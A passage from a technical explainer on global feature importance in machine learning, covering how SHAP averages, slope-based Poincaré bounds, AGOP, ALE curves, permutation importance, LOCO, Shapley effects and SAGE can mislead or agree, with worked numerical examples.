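The output equals x1 at all four data points. The SHAP value of x1 at (1, 0) is the average effect of fixing x1 before and after x2. With neither feature fixed, the average output is 0. Fixing x1 at 1 first lowers it to −1, because half the rows have an x2 of 1 or −1, and either value combined with x1 = 1 gives an output of −3. If x2 is already fixed at 0, fixing x1 raises the average from 0 to 1. These changes average to 0, and the SHAP value of x1 is also 0 at the other three points. The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, even though x1 alone determines the output at every data point.

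Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints. They divided the plane into a grid and treated the model's output in each cell as an unknown. SHAP values are linear in these outputs, so the researchers could require the first feature's SHAP value to be zero in every cell with data, and then maximise the difference in output between two cells that differ only in that feature.

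A normally trained model is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation. But training barely constrains the model's outputs where there are no data, so when features are correlated, those outputs can raise or lower a score by an unknown amount.

### Shuffling the columns makes a low score meaningful

The remedy is to look at all the combinations of feature values that the calculation uses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as every combination in which each feature stays within its own range in the data, so if the data form a ring, the extended support is the square around it. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model's output does not depend on that feature there. Since the extended support includes all the real data, a feature whose SHAP value is zero throughout it can be dropped without changing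 any real prediction.

With two features the proof is short. If the SHAP value of x1 is zero everywhere, the formula gives

f(x1, x2) = v(x2) − v(x1) + v(none)

where v(x1) is the average output with only x1 fixed. Now average both sides over x2. The left side becomes v(x1) and the right side becomes a constant minus v(x1), so v(x1) must itself be constant, and f depends only on x2. On the ring this argument breaks down because the equation holds only at the data points, so nobody can average it over all values of x2. For more features, the proof needs considerably more algebra.

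Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Let the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and draw each feature independently from its own distribution in the data, both to compute the SHAP values and to average them. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is then at most ε, some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below

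d²·ε

The factor d² makes this condition strict. A function that always outputs 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25 for any such model, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.25/d². That threshold is 0.0025 for 10 features and 0.000025 for 100. The error is also an average over the artificial combinations, so it could be larger on the real data.

Analysts can apply this by shuffling each column of the data table separately, running KernelSHAP on the shuffled table and averaging the absolute values. They don't need to retrain the model or change the software. A version of the theorem covers KernelSHAP directly, even if its estimates are far from the true SHAP values. This version adds a sampling-error term to ε, and that term shrinks as the table grows.

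In the four-point example, shuffling raises the mean absolute SHAP value of x1 from 0 to 0.5, which keeps x1 from being discarded by mistake. But x2 also scores 0.5, although it makes no difference at any real data point, so the scores still fail to rank x1 above x2.

### The order of the remaining features has no such guarantee

The theorems concern the lowest-ranked features, but most users care about the highest-ranked ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected ten recent scientific studies that use mean absolute SHAP values, and most focus on the top features. One picked the top 4 of 32 measurements from wastewater treatment plants for closer study, and another picked the top 20 of 48 variables that predict physiological age. Researchers were more cautious about discarding features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice even for discarding features, because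 better methods exist.

Averaged Shapley values can misrank features by share of variance even if the features are independent and the data have no holes. In the rare alarm example from the first section, this happened because of the difference between absolute values and squares. Interactions can also cause it. In the model x1·x2 + 0.4·x3 from the section on slopes, SHAP splits the product equally, so x1 and x2 each get x1·x2/2, with a mean absolute value of 0.125. x3 gets 0.4·x3, with a mean absolute value of 0.2, so it ranks first. It ranks last by total Sobol index, because that index counts the whole product for both x1 and x2.

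Splitting the credit equally is a reasonable way to divide up a prediction, but it is less suitable for deciding which feature to measure more accurately, because an error in x1 affects the whole product. An analyst who prefers the SHAP order therefore needs a reason for dividing credit equally and a reason for choosing the mean over the other summaries that Okeson and colleagues compared.

### Credit for rules that do not apply

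The switching model of Amoukou and Brunel, described earlier, shows how much SHAP and LIME add to a local explanation from elsewhere. It uses x1 and x2 when x6 is negative, and x3 and x4 when x6 is positive. If all four coefficients are 1 and the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the SHAP values at an input with a negative x6 include

φ_1 = ¾·x1 and φ_3 = ¼·x3

The quarter arises because half the comparisons with and without x3 leave x6 free, and in half of those the value drawn for x6 is positive, which activates the other rule. If x1 is 0.2 and x3 is 0.9, their SHAP values are 0.15 and about 0.23, so x3 gets more credit than x1 even though x3 currently has no effect and x1 does.

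LIME weights the two rules almost equally. With its default bandwidth for six columns, about 52% of the sample weight falls on copies whose x6 has the same sign as the input's, and 48% on the rest. Its coefficients for x1 and x3 are therefore 0.52 and 0.48 times what they would be if each feature's rule always applied.

Amoukou and Brunel tested how often the two highest-scoring features other than x6 were the two in use at the input. LIME was right 53% of the time, which is close to guessing among x1 to x4. SHAP was right 41% of the time. Its exact values in the formulas above would be right about 80% of the time, so the leak between rules cannot account for most of SHAP's errors. Their own method, which measures importance separately within each region, was right 97% of the time.

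Their theorem that SHAP can credit a feature that is both locally and "globally irrelevant" sounds worse than it is, because they call a feature globally important only if it helps to define the boundaries between regions. In this model only x6 does, so x3 counts as globally irrelevant even though it determines the output for half of all inputs and has a total Sobol index of 0.25. A feature that the model uses in neither a rule nor a boundary always gets a SHAP value of zero, because fixing it never changes the average output.

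The leak affects a global ranking less than it affects a single explanation. SHAP gives x3 too much credit on inputs where it is unused and too little where it is used, but in this example the two errors cancel when averaged over all inputs. Each of x1 to x4 has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.25, the same as if SHAP had credited only the active rule.

Averaging ranks the switch, x6, too low. Its mean is 0.23, just below those of the other four, but its total Sobol index is 0.5, twice theirs. Changing x6 replaces one rule with the other, which often changes the output a lot. SHAP attributes only part of that change to x6 and divides the rest among the features in the rules.

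### What the impossibility theorems cover

The broadest negative result about SHAP comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask what a feature's score reveals about the model near one input, for example whether raising the feature slightly would raise the output. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

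- It is complete, which means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over some baseline, such as the training data.
- It is linear, which means that if the model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

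The result also assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the possible models include piecewise linear functions with a few pieces, which ReLU networks can represent. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when deciding which of two local behaviours the model has.

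For example, in a model with one feature, the SHAP value is the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the output equals x near x = 0.1. The SHAP value at 0.1 is then 0 if the average output is 0.1, and 1 if the average is −0.9. Changing the model only far from 0.1 can move the average between these two values, while the slope at 0.1 stays at 1.

The theorem guarantees failure only in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also checked typical cases. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether the scores showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.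 These experiments are more worrying than the theorem alone because the networks were not designed to produce misleading scores.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result: linear attributions cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The paper argues that this is more surprising than a failure on complex models. The contrast with the result of Bilodeau and colleagues is smaller than this suggests, because their counterexamples need only a few linear pieces.

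None of these results proves that a global SHAP ranking must fail. Bilodeau and colleagues consider one feature at one input, while a ranking combines scores from the whole dataset. In the one-feature model, a SHAP value of zero at x = 0.1 doesn't determine the slope there, but a value of zero at every x means that the output is constant. So their theorem is compatible with the result that a feature with zero SHAP values over the whole extended support can be dropped. But it undermines the argument that the average must be trustworthy because each SHAP value accurately describes how the model behaves around its input.

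## What can averaged slopes correctly say about a whole model?

Averaged slopes can correctly describe a model's linear trend and prove that a feature hardly matters. With additional calculations, they can also show which combinations of features a model uses and how its output changes as one feature varies. Each result holds only under certain conditions, and most of the results require independent features.

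### The mean slope measures the linear trend

Suppose the features are independent and each follows a normal distribution. The mean slope for a feature then equals its coefficient in the linear function that best fits the model over the whole dataset by least squares. This follows from Stein's lemma, which takes one line to prove for a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1. The normal density φ satisfies φ′(x) = −x·φ(x), so integration by parts gives

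mean slope = ∫ f′(x)·φ(x) dx = ∫ x·f(x)·φ(x) dx

The right-hand side is the covariance of the feature and the output. Because the feature has variance 1, this covariance is also the slope of the least-squares line. With several features, the same calculation works for each one while the others stay fixed, and averaging over the others completes the proof.

For f(x) = x³, the slope at x = 0 is 0, but the mean slope over a standard normal distribution is 3. The best-fitting line is 3x, which accounts for 60% of the output's variance. For f(x) = x² over the same distribution, the mean slope is 0 and the best-fitting line is flat, although x completely determines the output. A mean slope of zero therefore rules out only a linear trend.

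If a feature isn't normally distributed, the model's mean slope may differ from the slope of the best line. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1, the functions x, x³ and x¹⁰⁰ all have a mean slope of 1, but their best lines have slopes of 1, 0.9 and 0.06. *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) gives a more general identity that covers this case. For a uniform feature, the slope of the best line is the average of the model's slopes with weights 6x(1 − x). These weights are largest in the middle of the range and fall to zero at the ends. The best line for x¹⁰⁰ is nearly flat because the function rises almost entirely near x = 1, where the weights are small.

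In the small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the weighted and unweighted average slopes happen to agree: 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. The best linear fit on the unit square is therefore x2 − 1/2. This fit omits x1 and accounts for two thirds of the variance of f.

### A small mean squared slope rules a feature out

Squaring the slopes before averaging gives a stronger result, which does not depend on the model being close to linear. It rests on the Poincaré inequality. If a function g of one feature averages zero, then

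average of g² ≤ C · average of (g′)²

where the constant C depends only on the feature's distribution. In words, a function that is flat nearly everywhere cannot stray far from its mean.

For a feature that is uniform between 0 and 1, C is 1/π². Because g averages zero, it is a sum of cosine waves with no constant term, a1·cos(πx) + a2·cos(2πx) + …. The average of g² is half the sum of the ak². Differentiating multiplies the k-th wave's size by kπ, so the average of (g′)² is half the sum of the k²π²·ak². Since k is at least 1, this is at least π² times the average of g². The two are equal only if g is a1·cos(πx).

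To apply this to a model with independent features, hold every feature except x1 fixed and subtract the model's average over x1. What remains is a function of x1 that averages zero and has the same slope as the model. The inequality therefore applies to it. Averaging over the other features turns the left-hand side into the variance that involves x1, and dividing by the variance of the output gives

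total Sobol index of x1 ≤ C · (mean squared slope for x1) / (variance of the output)

In the small network, the slopes for x1 in the four triangles are 0, 1, −1 and 0, so the mean squared slope is 0.5. The output's variance is 1/8, so the bound is 0.5 · 8/π² ≈ 0.405, and the true index is 1/3. For x2 the mean squared slope is 1.5 and the bound is 1.22, which is correct but uninformative because no index can exceed 1.

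A small bound is safe to act on, because a bound of 0.03 means the feature is involved in at most 3% of the variance, however complicated the model is. A large bound doesn't show that a feature is important, since the model's output may have small but steep ripples along that feature. Comparing two large bounds doesn't reliably rank their features either, because either bound could be far above the index it limits.

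Roustant and colleagues tested the method on a computer model that predicts the water level of the river Vienne in France from 37 independent features. They ran the model 20,000 times, and each run also returned the slopes for all 37 features. The computation this takes does not grow with the number of features, and the same is true when backpropagation computes a neural network's slopes. An earlier analysis had found bounds close to zero for 32 of the features. The table shows the other five.

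| Feature | Mean squared slope | Constant C | Bound | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel friction, section 11 | 0.0057 | 40.5 | 0.625 | 0.456 |
| Riverbed tilt, section 11 | 0.109 | 0.98 | 0.288 | 0.293 |
| Discharge | 0.000036 | 2,441 | 0.235 | 0.239 |
| Channel friction, section 12 | 0.00027 | 40.5 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| Riverbed tilt, section 12 | 0.0066 | 0.98 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

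Discharge ranks last and the tilt of section 12 ranks second by mean squared slope alone. Once the constants correct for the features' different units and ranges, the bounds put all five features in the right order. Two bounds fall just below the true index because of sampling error. The last two features could be dropped at the usual 5% threshold. With a cruder constant engineers had used before, the bound for the last feature was 0.116, too high to drop it.

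The procedure gives the correct order here because of properties of this river model. It fails on a simple model from Heredia and colleagues, described below.

For normally distributed features there is also a lower limit. The constant C is then the feature's variance, and the best linear fit already accounts for the squared mean slope times that variance. So

variance × (mean slope)² ≤ variance of the output that involves the feature ≤ variance × (mean squared slope)

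For x³ with a standard normal feature, the lower limit is 9, the variance is 15 and the upper limit is 27. The limits are close together when the slope barely changes from input to input. If the lower limit for one feature is above the upper limit for another, the slopes alone are enough to tell which feature matters more.

### Where the bound breaks down

The bound depends on how the analyst represents the features. For x1 + x2 with both features standard normal, the bound for each feature is 1/2, exactly its total Sobol index. Replacing the values with their quantiles, as in an earlier section, is a common way to tidy up data. It leaves the indices at 1/2 but makes the mean squared slopes infinite, so the bound becomes infinite too. The slope with respect to a quantile is 1/φ(x), where φ is the standard normal density and x is the value at that quantile. This slope is 2.5 at the median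 and about 297 at the 99.9th percentile.

Some distributions have no finite C, such as those with heavy tails, where extreme values are fairly common, and those with an empty gap in the data. A nearly empty gap makes C large. Suppose 1% of the data lie between 1 and 2, and the rest are split evenly between the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A function that is flat on both outer intervals and rises by 1 across the middle has a variance of 0.248 and a mean squared slope of 0.01. C must therefore be at least 24.8, compared with 0.9 for data spread evenly from 0 to 3.

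Estimating the average slope from a sample adds another risk, because the theorem applies to the exact average. Two ReLU units can make an output that rises from 0 to 1 within a thousandth of a feature's range and is flat elsewhere. A random sample of 150 inputs has an 86% chance of missing the rise. Every sampled slope is then zero, and so is the estimated bound, even if this feature determines the output.

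### Weighted slopes

Heredia and colleagues tighten the bound by weighting each slope according to the feature's value. Their standard choice of weight makes the bound exact whenever the output is linear in the feature. For a feature distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, this weight is x(1 − x)/2, and the bound's constant is 1. Suitable weights also exist for many heavy-tailed distributions, where the ordinary bound is unavailable.

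In the small network, this weight lowers the bound for x2 from 1.22 to 1.08 but raises the bound for x1 from 0.405 to 0.417. The network is closer to linear in x2 than in x1.

One of their test models is x1 + x2² + x3³ + x4⁴ + x5⁵, with all features uniform between 0 and 1. The values below follow from their formulas.

| Feature | Total Sobol index | Ordinary bound | Bound with the linear weight |
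|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.215 | 0.26 | 0.215 |
| x2 | 0.230 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| x3 | 0.208 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| x4 | 0.184 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| x5 | 0.163 | 0.73 | 0.29 |

The least important feature, x5, has the largest ordinary bound. Weighting removes most of the excess, but x5 still has the largest bound. The bounds become exact only when each feature has its own weight, matched to the shape of its effect. Heredia and colleagues estimate those shapes from 150 runs, and the resulting bounds were the most accurate of those they compared. But in an additive model like this one, anyone who has estimated the shape of a feature's effect can compute its share of the variance without a bound. The method is more useful when features interact. In a second test model, which multiplies the features' effects, the matched weight gave the only informative bound for the most important feature, while the ordinary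 bound was above 1.

The matched weights also require that the output only rises or only falls as the input increases. In a model of flood protection, the cost of a dyke first falls and then rises with its height, and every upper bound on the importance of height was poor.

All of this assumes independent features. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) relaxes the assumption by grouping dependent features into blocks and bounding the share of variance that involves each block. In the flood model, the river's flow rate and friction coefficient form one block. With 80 runs per estimate and one common form of dependence, the weighted bounds were tighter than the ordinary ones for every block. With another form, which ties low values together more strongly, the bound for flow rate and friction was loose. A block's bound cannot show which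 of its features matters. Heredia writes that slope-based measures are mainly useful for screening out unimportant inputs.

The same weights can correct the bound in the quantile example. Heredia's formula for a uniform feature multiplies each squared slope by φ(x)², where x is the normal value at that quantile. This cancels the 1/φ(x)² in the squared slope, so the bound is 1/2 again.

Signed slopes can measure more than a linear trend if the average weights each slope by its location. Heredia and colleagues split the output into waves, as in the proof above, and compute the size of each wave from slopes. In the small network, the slopes for x1 in the top and bottom triangles cancel in a plain mean. Multiplying each slope by sin(πx1)·cos(πx2) before averaging prevents this, because the cosine is negative in the top triangle and positive in the bottom one. The average becomes −1/π, and the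 corresponding wave has a variance of 4/π⁴, or 32.9% of the output's variance.

The slopes and the output's variance are enough to place the total Sobol index of x1 between 0.329 and 0.405. The best linear fit shows that the index of x2 is at least two thirds, so x2 ranks above x1. In the flood model, a few waves per feature also gave a good estimate for dyke height, where the upper bounds had failed. But the number of possible waves grows quickly with the number of features, and Heredia and colleagues say that choosing among them is difficult in high dimensions.

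### Which directions does the model use?

A model may respond to a combination of features, such as their sum, rather than to each one separately. One can look for such combinations by averaging products of slopes. For each input, make a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the slope for feature i times the slope for feature j. The average of these tables over the data is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

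AGOP = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x)·∇f(x)ᵀ

where ∇f(x) is the column of slopes at the input x. Its diagonal contains the mean squared slopes. The other entries record whether the slopes for two features tend to have the same sign.

For any unit vector v, vᵀ·AGOP·v is the model's mean squared slope along v. If it is zero, the output does not change along v anywhere in the data, provided the data have no gaps. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) on the unit square has slopes of (1, 1) on half the inputs and (0, 0) on the rest, so all four entries of its AGOP are 0.5. The mean squared slope is 1 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). The AGOP therefore shows that the model uses only the sum of the two features, whereas a ranking would show only that they tie.

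Engineers call this approach the method of active subspaces. They compute the eigenvectors of the matrix, which are perpendicular directions, and keep the few with the largest mean squared slopes. If the features are independent and standard normal, the Poincaré inequality guarantees that averaging the model over the discarded directions causes a mean squared error no larger than the sum of their mean squared slopes.

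The AGOP still has the weaknesses of mean squared slopes. For the full small network it is

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.5 |

Feature x1 affects the output only through its interaction with x2, though the zeros might suggest that the two features act separately. The zeros arise because the product of the two slopes is 1 in the top triangle and −1 in the bottom one, and these values cancel when averaged. The models x1·x2 + 0.4·x3 and x1²/2 + x2²/2 + 0.4·x3 from an earlier section also have the same AGOP, although x3 is the least important feature in one and the most important in the other.

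*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces the idea to statistical work from 1989 and lists recent uses that include monitoring and steering AI models. Much of the current interest comes from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, which appeared in *Science* as *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (2024). They conjectured that, for each layer with weight matrix W, training makes WᵀW proportional to the AGOP computed for that layer's inputs.

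They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For four tasks with photographs of faces, it was above 0.97 in the first layer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues' most telling experiment used a network that detects lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy. The largest entries on the diagonal of the AGOP were around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eye area that the AGOP had picked out lowered it by 27.22%. This confirmed what the averaged slopes had indicated, that the network as a whole relied heavily on the area around the eyes, which its designers did not expect. The experiment compares only two parts of the face, so it supports this broad pattern more than any ranking of pixels.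 Averaging also works better here because eyes and lips appear in roughly the same place in every photograph.

In another test, they trained new networks on only the 2% of pixels with the largest diagonal entries in the first layer's WᵀW. These networks were consistently more accurate than ones trained on whole photographs.

*Feature learning as alignment* (2024) compared the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a trained network with that of the rule behind its data, a sum of products of neighbouring features, and found them similar. This suggests that scientists can use a network's AGOP to learn about the data as well as the model, provided the network has learned the rule well.

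The link with the weights is less secure. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) call the conjecture an educated guess and construct training problems in which it is provably false, with almost no correlation between the two matrices. They derive a different formula that must hold once training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) has converged. This formula generally matched the weights of five-layer image networks better than the AGOP did. The AGOP is still a valid summary of slopes, since its definition does not involve the weights, but the weights are not a safe substitute for it. In the small, untrained network, for example, the diagonal entries of the first-layer WᵀW are 2 for both features, while those of the AGOP are 0.5 and 1.5.

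Pooling can also hide differences between groups of inputs. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that depends on x1, x3 and x5 when x0 is positive, and on x9, x11 and x13 otherwise. A single AGOP for all the data marks all seven features as relevant but does not show that each input uses only x0 and three others. The paper's method therefore splits the data in two along the top eigenvector of an AGOP, repeats this within each part, and ends with a separate AGOP for each group. In the example, the first split was on x0, and the AGOP for each half then showed that half's three features.

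Exact slopes would miss a jump at x0 = 0, as they miss the switch in Amoukou and Brunel's model. Beaglehole and colleagues first fit a smooth model to the data, which turns the jump into a steep slope. Their method predicted better than 31 others across 100 regression datasets, so the splits and directions it finds are useful for prediction, but this comparison did not test the order of the features within a group.

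### Adding slopes up along one feature

A single average discards the place where each slope occurred. Accumulated local effects, or ALE, retain it for one feature at a time. At each value t of the feature, the method averages the slopes of the inputs that have that value, and then adds these averages up from the bottom of the range:

ALE(x1) = ∫ from the minimum to x1 of [average slope for x1 among inputs with x1 = t] dt − constant

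The constant makes the curve's average zero. In practice, the software divides the feature's range into bins. For each row of data, it sets the feature to the lower and then the upper edge of the row's bin, keeps the other features fixed, and records the change in the output. It averages these changes within each bin and adds up the averages from left to right. This requires only the model's outputs, so it also works for random forests and captures sudden jumps.

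ALE curves work for several models where a simple average of slopes fails. For x1² + 0.1·x2, with x1 uniform between −1 and 1, the mean slope for x1 is 0, but its ALE curve is the parabola x1² − 1/3. For x1 + 0.1·sin(50·x2), the curve for x2 stays between −0.1 and 0.1, however steep it is. When the features are independent, the variance of a feature's curve equals the output variance that the feature produces on its own. Dividing this by the total output variance gives a lower bound on the feature's total Sobol index.

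ALE differs most from other curves of this kind when features are correlated. It moves each row only to the edges of its own bin, so it rarely evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. It also gives a flat curve to a feature that the model ignores, even if that feature is strongly correlated with one that the model uses.

The curve is harder to interpret when correlated features interact. Suppose the model is x1·x2 and the two features are nearly always equal. The slope for x1 is x2, which is about t among inputs with x1 = t, so the curve is a parabola, x1²/2 minus a constant. But if we vary x1 for any single input and hold x2 fixed, the output changes along a straight line. The curve has a different shape because it joins short steps taken from different inputs.

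Interactions can be entirely absent from ALE curves for single features. In the small network, at any value of x1, inputs with slope 1 and inputs with slope −1 are equally common. The average slope is therefore 0, and the ALE curve for x1 is a flat line at zero. The curve for x2 is the line x2 − 1/2, which accounts for two thirds of the variance, and the interaction accounts for the remaining third. Second-order ALE can recover the interaction by adding up how the slope for one feature changes as the other moves, which gives a surface for each pair of features. With 100 features there are 4,950 surfaces, and all of them can still miss interactions among three or more features.

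## Which methods measure global importance, and what does each measure?

Four standard methods measure a feature's global importance directly: permutation importance, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), Shapley effects and SAGE. Each removes a feature's information and measures how this affects predictions across the whole dataset. They remove it in different ways, so they measure different things and can rank the same features differently.

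The calculations below use squared error. For the small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the unit square, the outcome y equals f(x1, x2), with no noise.

### Four procedures

Permutation importance needs only one trained model. The analyst measures the model's error on test data, shuffles one feature's column so that each row gets another row's value, and measures the error again. The importance is the increase:

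PI_j = average of L(f(x with another row's value of feature j), y) − average of L(f(x), y)

Here L is the loss, such as the squared error. The result measures how much this particular model relies on the feature. With 20 features and ten shuffles of each, the method requires 200 passes through the test data and no retraining.

In the small network, the output variance that involves x1 is 1/24, which is half the average squared change in the output when x1 gets a new random value. The permutation importance of x1 is the full average, 1/12, and that of x2 is 1/4.

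LOCO trains a new model without the feature and compares the errors:

LOCO_j = error of the best model without feature j − error of the best model with all features

In practice, trained models are used in place of the best possible ones, and scoring d features requires d + 1 models. The score measures how much worse the best possible prediction becomes without the feature. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) point out in *Feature Importance* that, for squared error, this is the total Sobol index before dividing by the variance. Without x1, the best prediction for the small network is x2 − 1/2, whose error is 1/24. Without x2, the best prediction is always 0, whose error is 1/8. Permutation importance is twice as large because it gives the original model a wrong value for the feature, while a model retrained without the feature predicts the average over it.

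Shapley effects divide up the variance of the outcome. Each set S of features gets the share of variance that it can explain:

v(S) = variance of (average y given the features in S) / variance of y

The Shapley formula from the section on SHAP then averages what a feature adds to every possible set of other features. In the small network, x1 explains nothing by itself and adds 1/3 once x2 is known, so its Shapley effect is 1/6. x2 explains 2/3 by itself and adds 1 once x1 is known, so its Shapley effect is 5/6. Shapley effects always add up to the share that all the features explain together, which is 1 here.

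With d features there are 2ᵈ sets of features, so analysts sample them. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that the number of sampled sets must be proportional to the number of data points for the estimates to be accurate, which could mean refitting a model thousands of times.

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) avoids the refitting. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* defines the value of a set as the fall in one model's error when it has those features:

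v(S) = error of the model's average output − error of the model's average output given the features in S

The Shapley formula again divides the total among the features. SAGE therefore measures how much each feature contributes to the accuracy of an existing model. It estimates the scores by adding features in random orders. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples, and the paper suggests stopping when the largest standard error is, for example, 1% of the range of the scores.

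| Method | Models to train, for d features | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 1 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| LOCO | d + 1 | 1/24 | 1/8 |
| Shapley effects | up to 2ᵈ, or a large sample | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| SAGE | 1 | 1/48 | 5/48 |

All four methods rank x2 first. Its score is three times that of x1 by permutation importance and LOCO, but five times by Shapley effects and SAGE. The ratios differ because of the interaction between the features, which has a variance of 1/24. Permutation importance and LOCO count all of this variance toward each feature's score, while the Shapley formula gives each feature half.

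The SAGE scores here equal the Shapley effects times the output's variance, which is 1/8, because the network predicts the outcome perfectly. For a model that makes mistakes, SAGE scores can differ from this product. None of the four depends on a feature's units, so replacing gene counts with their logarithms changes nothing as long as the model undoes the logarithm.

### SAGE is an average of local scores

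A SAGE score is the average over the dataset of SHAP values computed for the model's loss on each input rather than its output. At (0.8, 0.7) the small network's output is 0.4. Guessing the average output, 0, would give a squared error of 0.16. Knowing x1 alone leaves the guess at 0, and knowing x2 alone moves it to 0.2, which cuts the error to 0.04. The Shapley formula assigns 0.02 to x1 and 0.14 to x2, which add up to the full 0.16.

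A feature can also get a negative score. At (0.1, 0.8) the output is 0, so guessing the average is already correct. Knowing only x2 moves the guess to 0.3, which is worse. x2 scores −0.045 and x1 scores 0.045.

The usual SHAP ranking takes absolute values so that positive and negative scores don't cancel. SAGE's global score is exactly the average of its local scores, with their signs kept. Cancellation is correct here because a feature that improves some predictions and worsens others should get credit only for the net improvement. Averaging local scores requires the true outcomes, though, and is slower than sampling the global score directly.

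### Copies and near-copies

The methods can give completely different results when features are correlated. Suppose x1 and x2 are exact copies with variance 1, and the outcome equals both. Many models then predict the outcome perfectly.

| Model | Permutation importance of x1 and x2 | LOCO | Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
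| 3·x1 − 2·x2 | 18 and 8 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Retraining the model without one of the copies doesn't increase its error, because it can use the other copy. Shuffling x1 increases the error if the model uses x1. The three models make the same predictions on every real input and differ only on the rows that shuffling creates, where the copies no longer match.

Harel and colleagues give the example of a dataset that records each person's height in both centimetres and inches. A lasso regression may put all its weight on one of the two columns, while a ridge regression splits the weight equally. The two models make the same predictions but rely on different columns. Harel and colleagues also prove that, except in the trivial case where every feature scores zero, no score with the properties of SHAP can guarantee that a model's importance scores match those of the data, even when the model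 predicts perfectly.

SAGE, like SHAP, has two versions, and they give different scores here. One draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, and gives each copy 0.5 in all three models. The other, which is the paper's sampling method, draws the missing features independently of the known ones. It gives x1 and x2 scores of 1 and 0 for the first model, and 3 and −2 for the last. These scores describe the model's formula more than the information in the features.

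Three methods can give three different rankings when two features are near-copies of each other. Suppose the outcome is 2·x1 + x3 and the model has learned this exactly. Every feature is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The model does not use x2, which has a correlation of 0.95 with x1, and x3 is independent of both.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 | 0 | 2 | x1, x3, x2 |
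| LOCO | 0.39 | 0 | 1 | x3, x1, x2 |
| Shapley effects | 44% | 36% | 20% | x1, x2, x3 |

The model relies most on x1, but x3 is the hardest to replace because x2 can substitute for most of x1. Shapley effects give x2 a large share of the importance because x2 would predict well without x1.

The right ranking depends on the decision. Someone who can measure only two features should choose x1 and x3, which together explain all of the variance. The two features with the largest Shapley effects, x1 and x2, explain only 80%. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen to argue that satisfying the Shapley axioms does not make a score suitable for selecting features. LOCO can also mislead when used for selection, because it gives both exact copies a score of zero even though dropping both would lose all the information they carry.

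Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values take far more computation than LOCO and offer little beyond it. They recommend dividing each LOCO score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model this gives the squared coefficients, here 4, 0 and 1. In nonlinear models it does not always remove the effect of correlation, and when one feature is an exact copy of another it divides zero by zero. Methods that correct for correlation more fully are less reliable because they have to estimate the outcome for combinations of feature values that rarely occur.

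### Useful for prediction, unrelated to the outcome

A feature can improve predictions without being related to the outcome at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two channels of a brain recording. One contains the brain signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and the other contains only the heartbeat:

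x1 = signal + heartbeat

x2 = heartbeat

The best model subtracts channel x2 from channel x1 and recovers the signal exactly. Because the model is linear, its local explanation is the same at every input and has no approximation error. But it gives the two channels weights of equal size, even though x2 contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used these weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

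The global measures also assign importance to x2. The figures below assume that the signal and the heartbeat are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance | 10 | 8 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.8 |
| Shapley effects | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of the outcome's variance that the channel explains alone | 0.2 | 0 |

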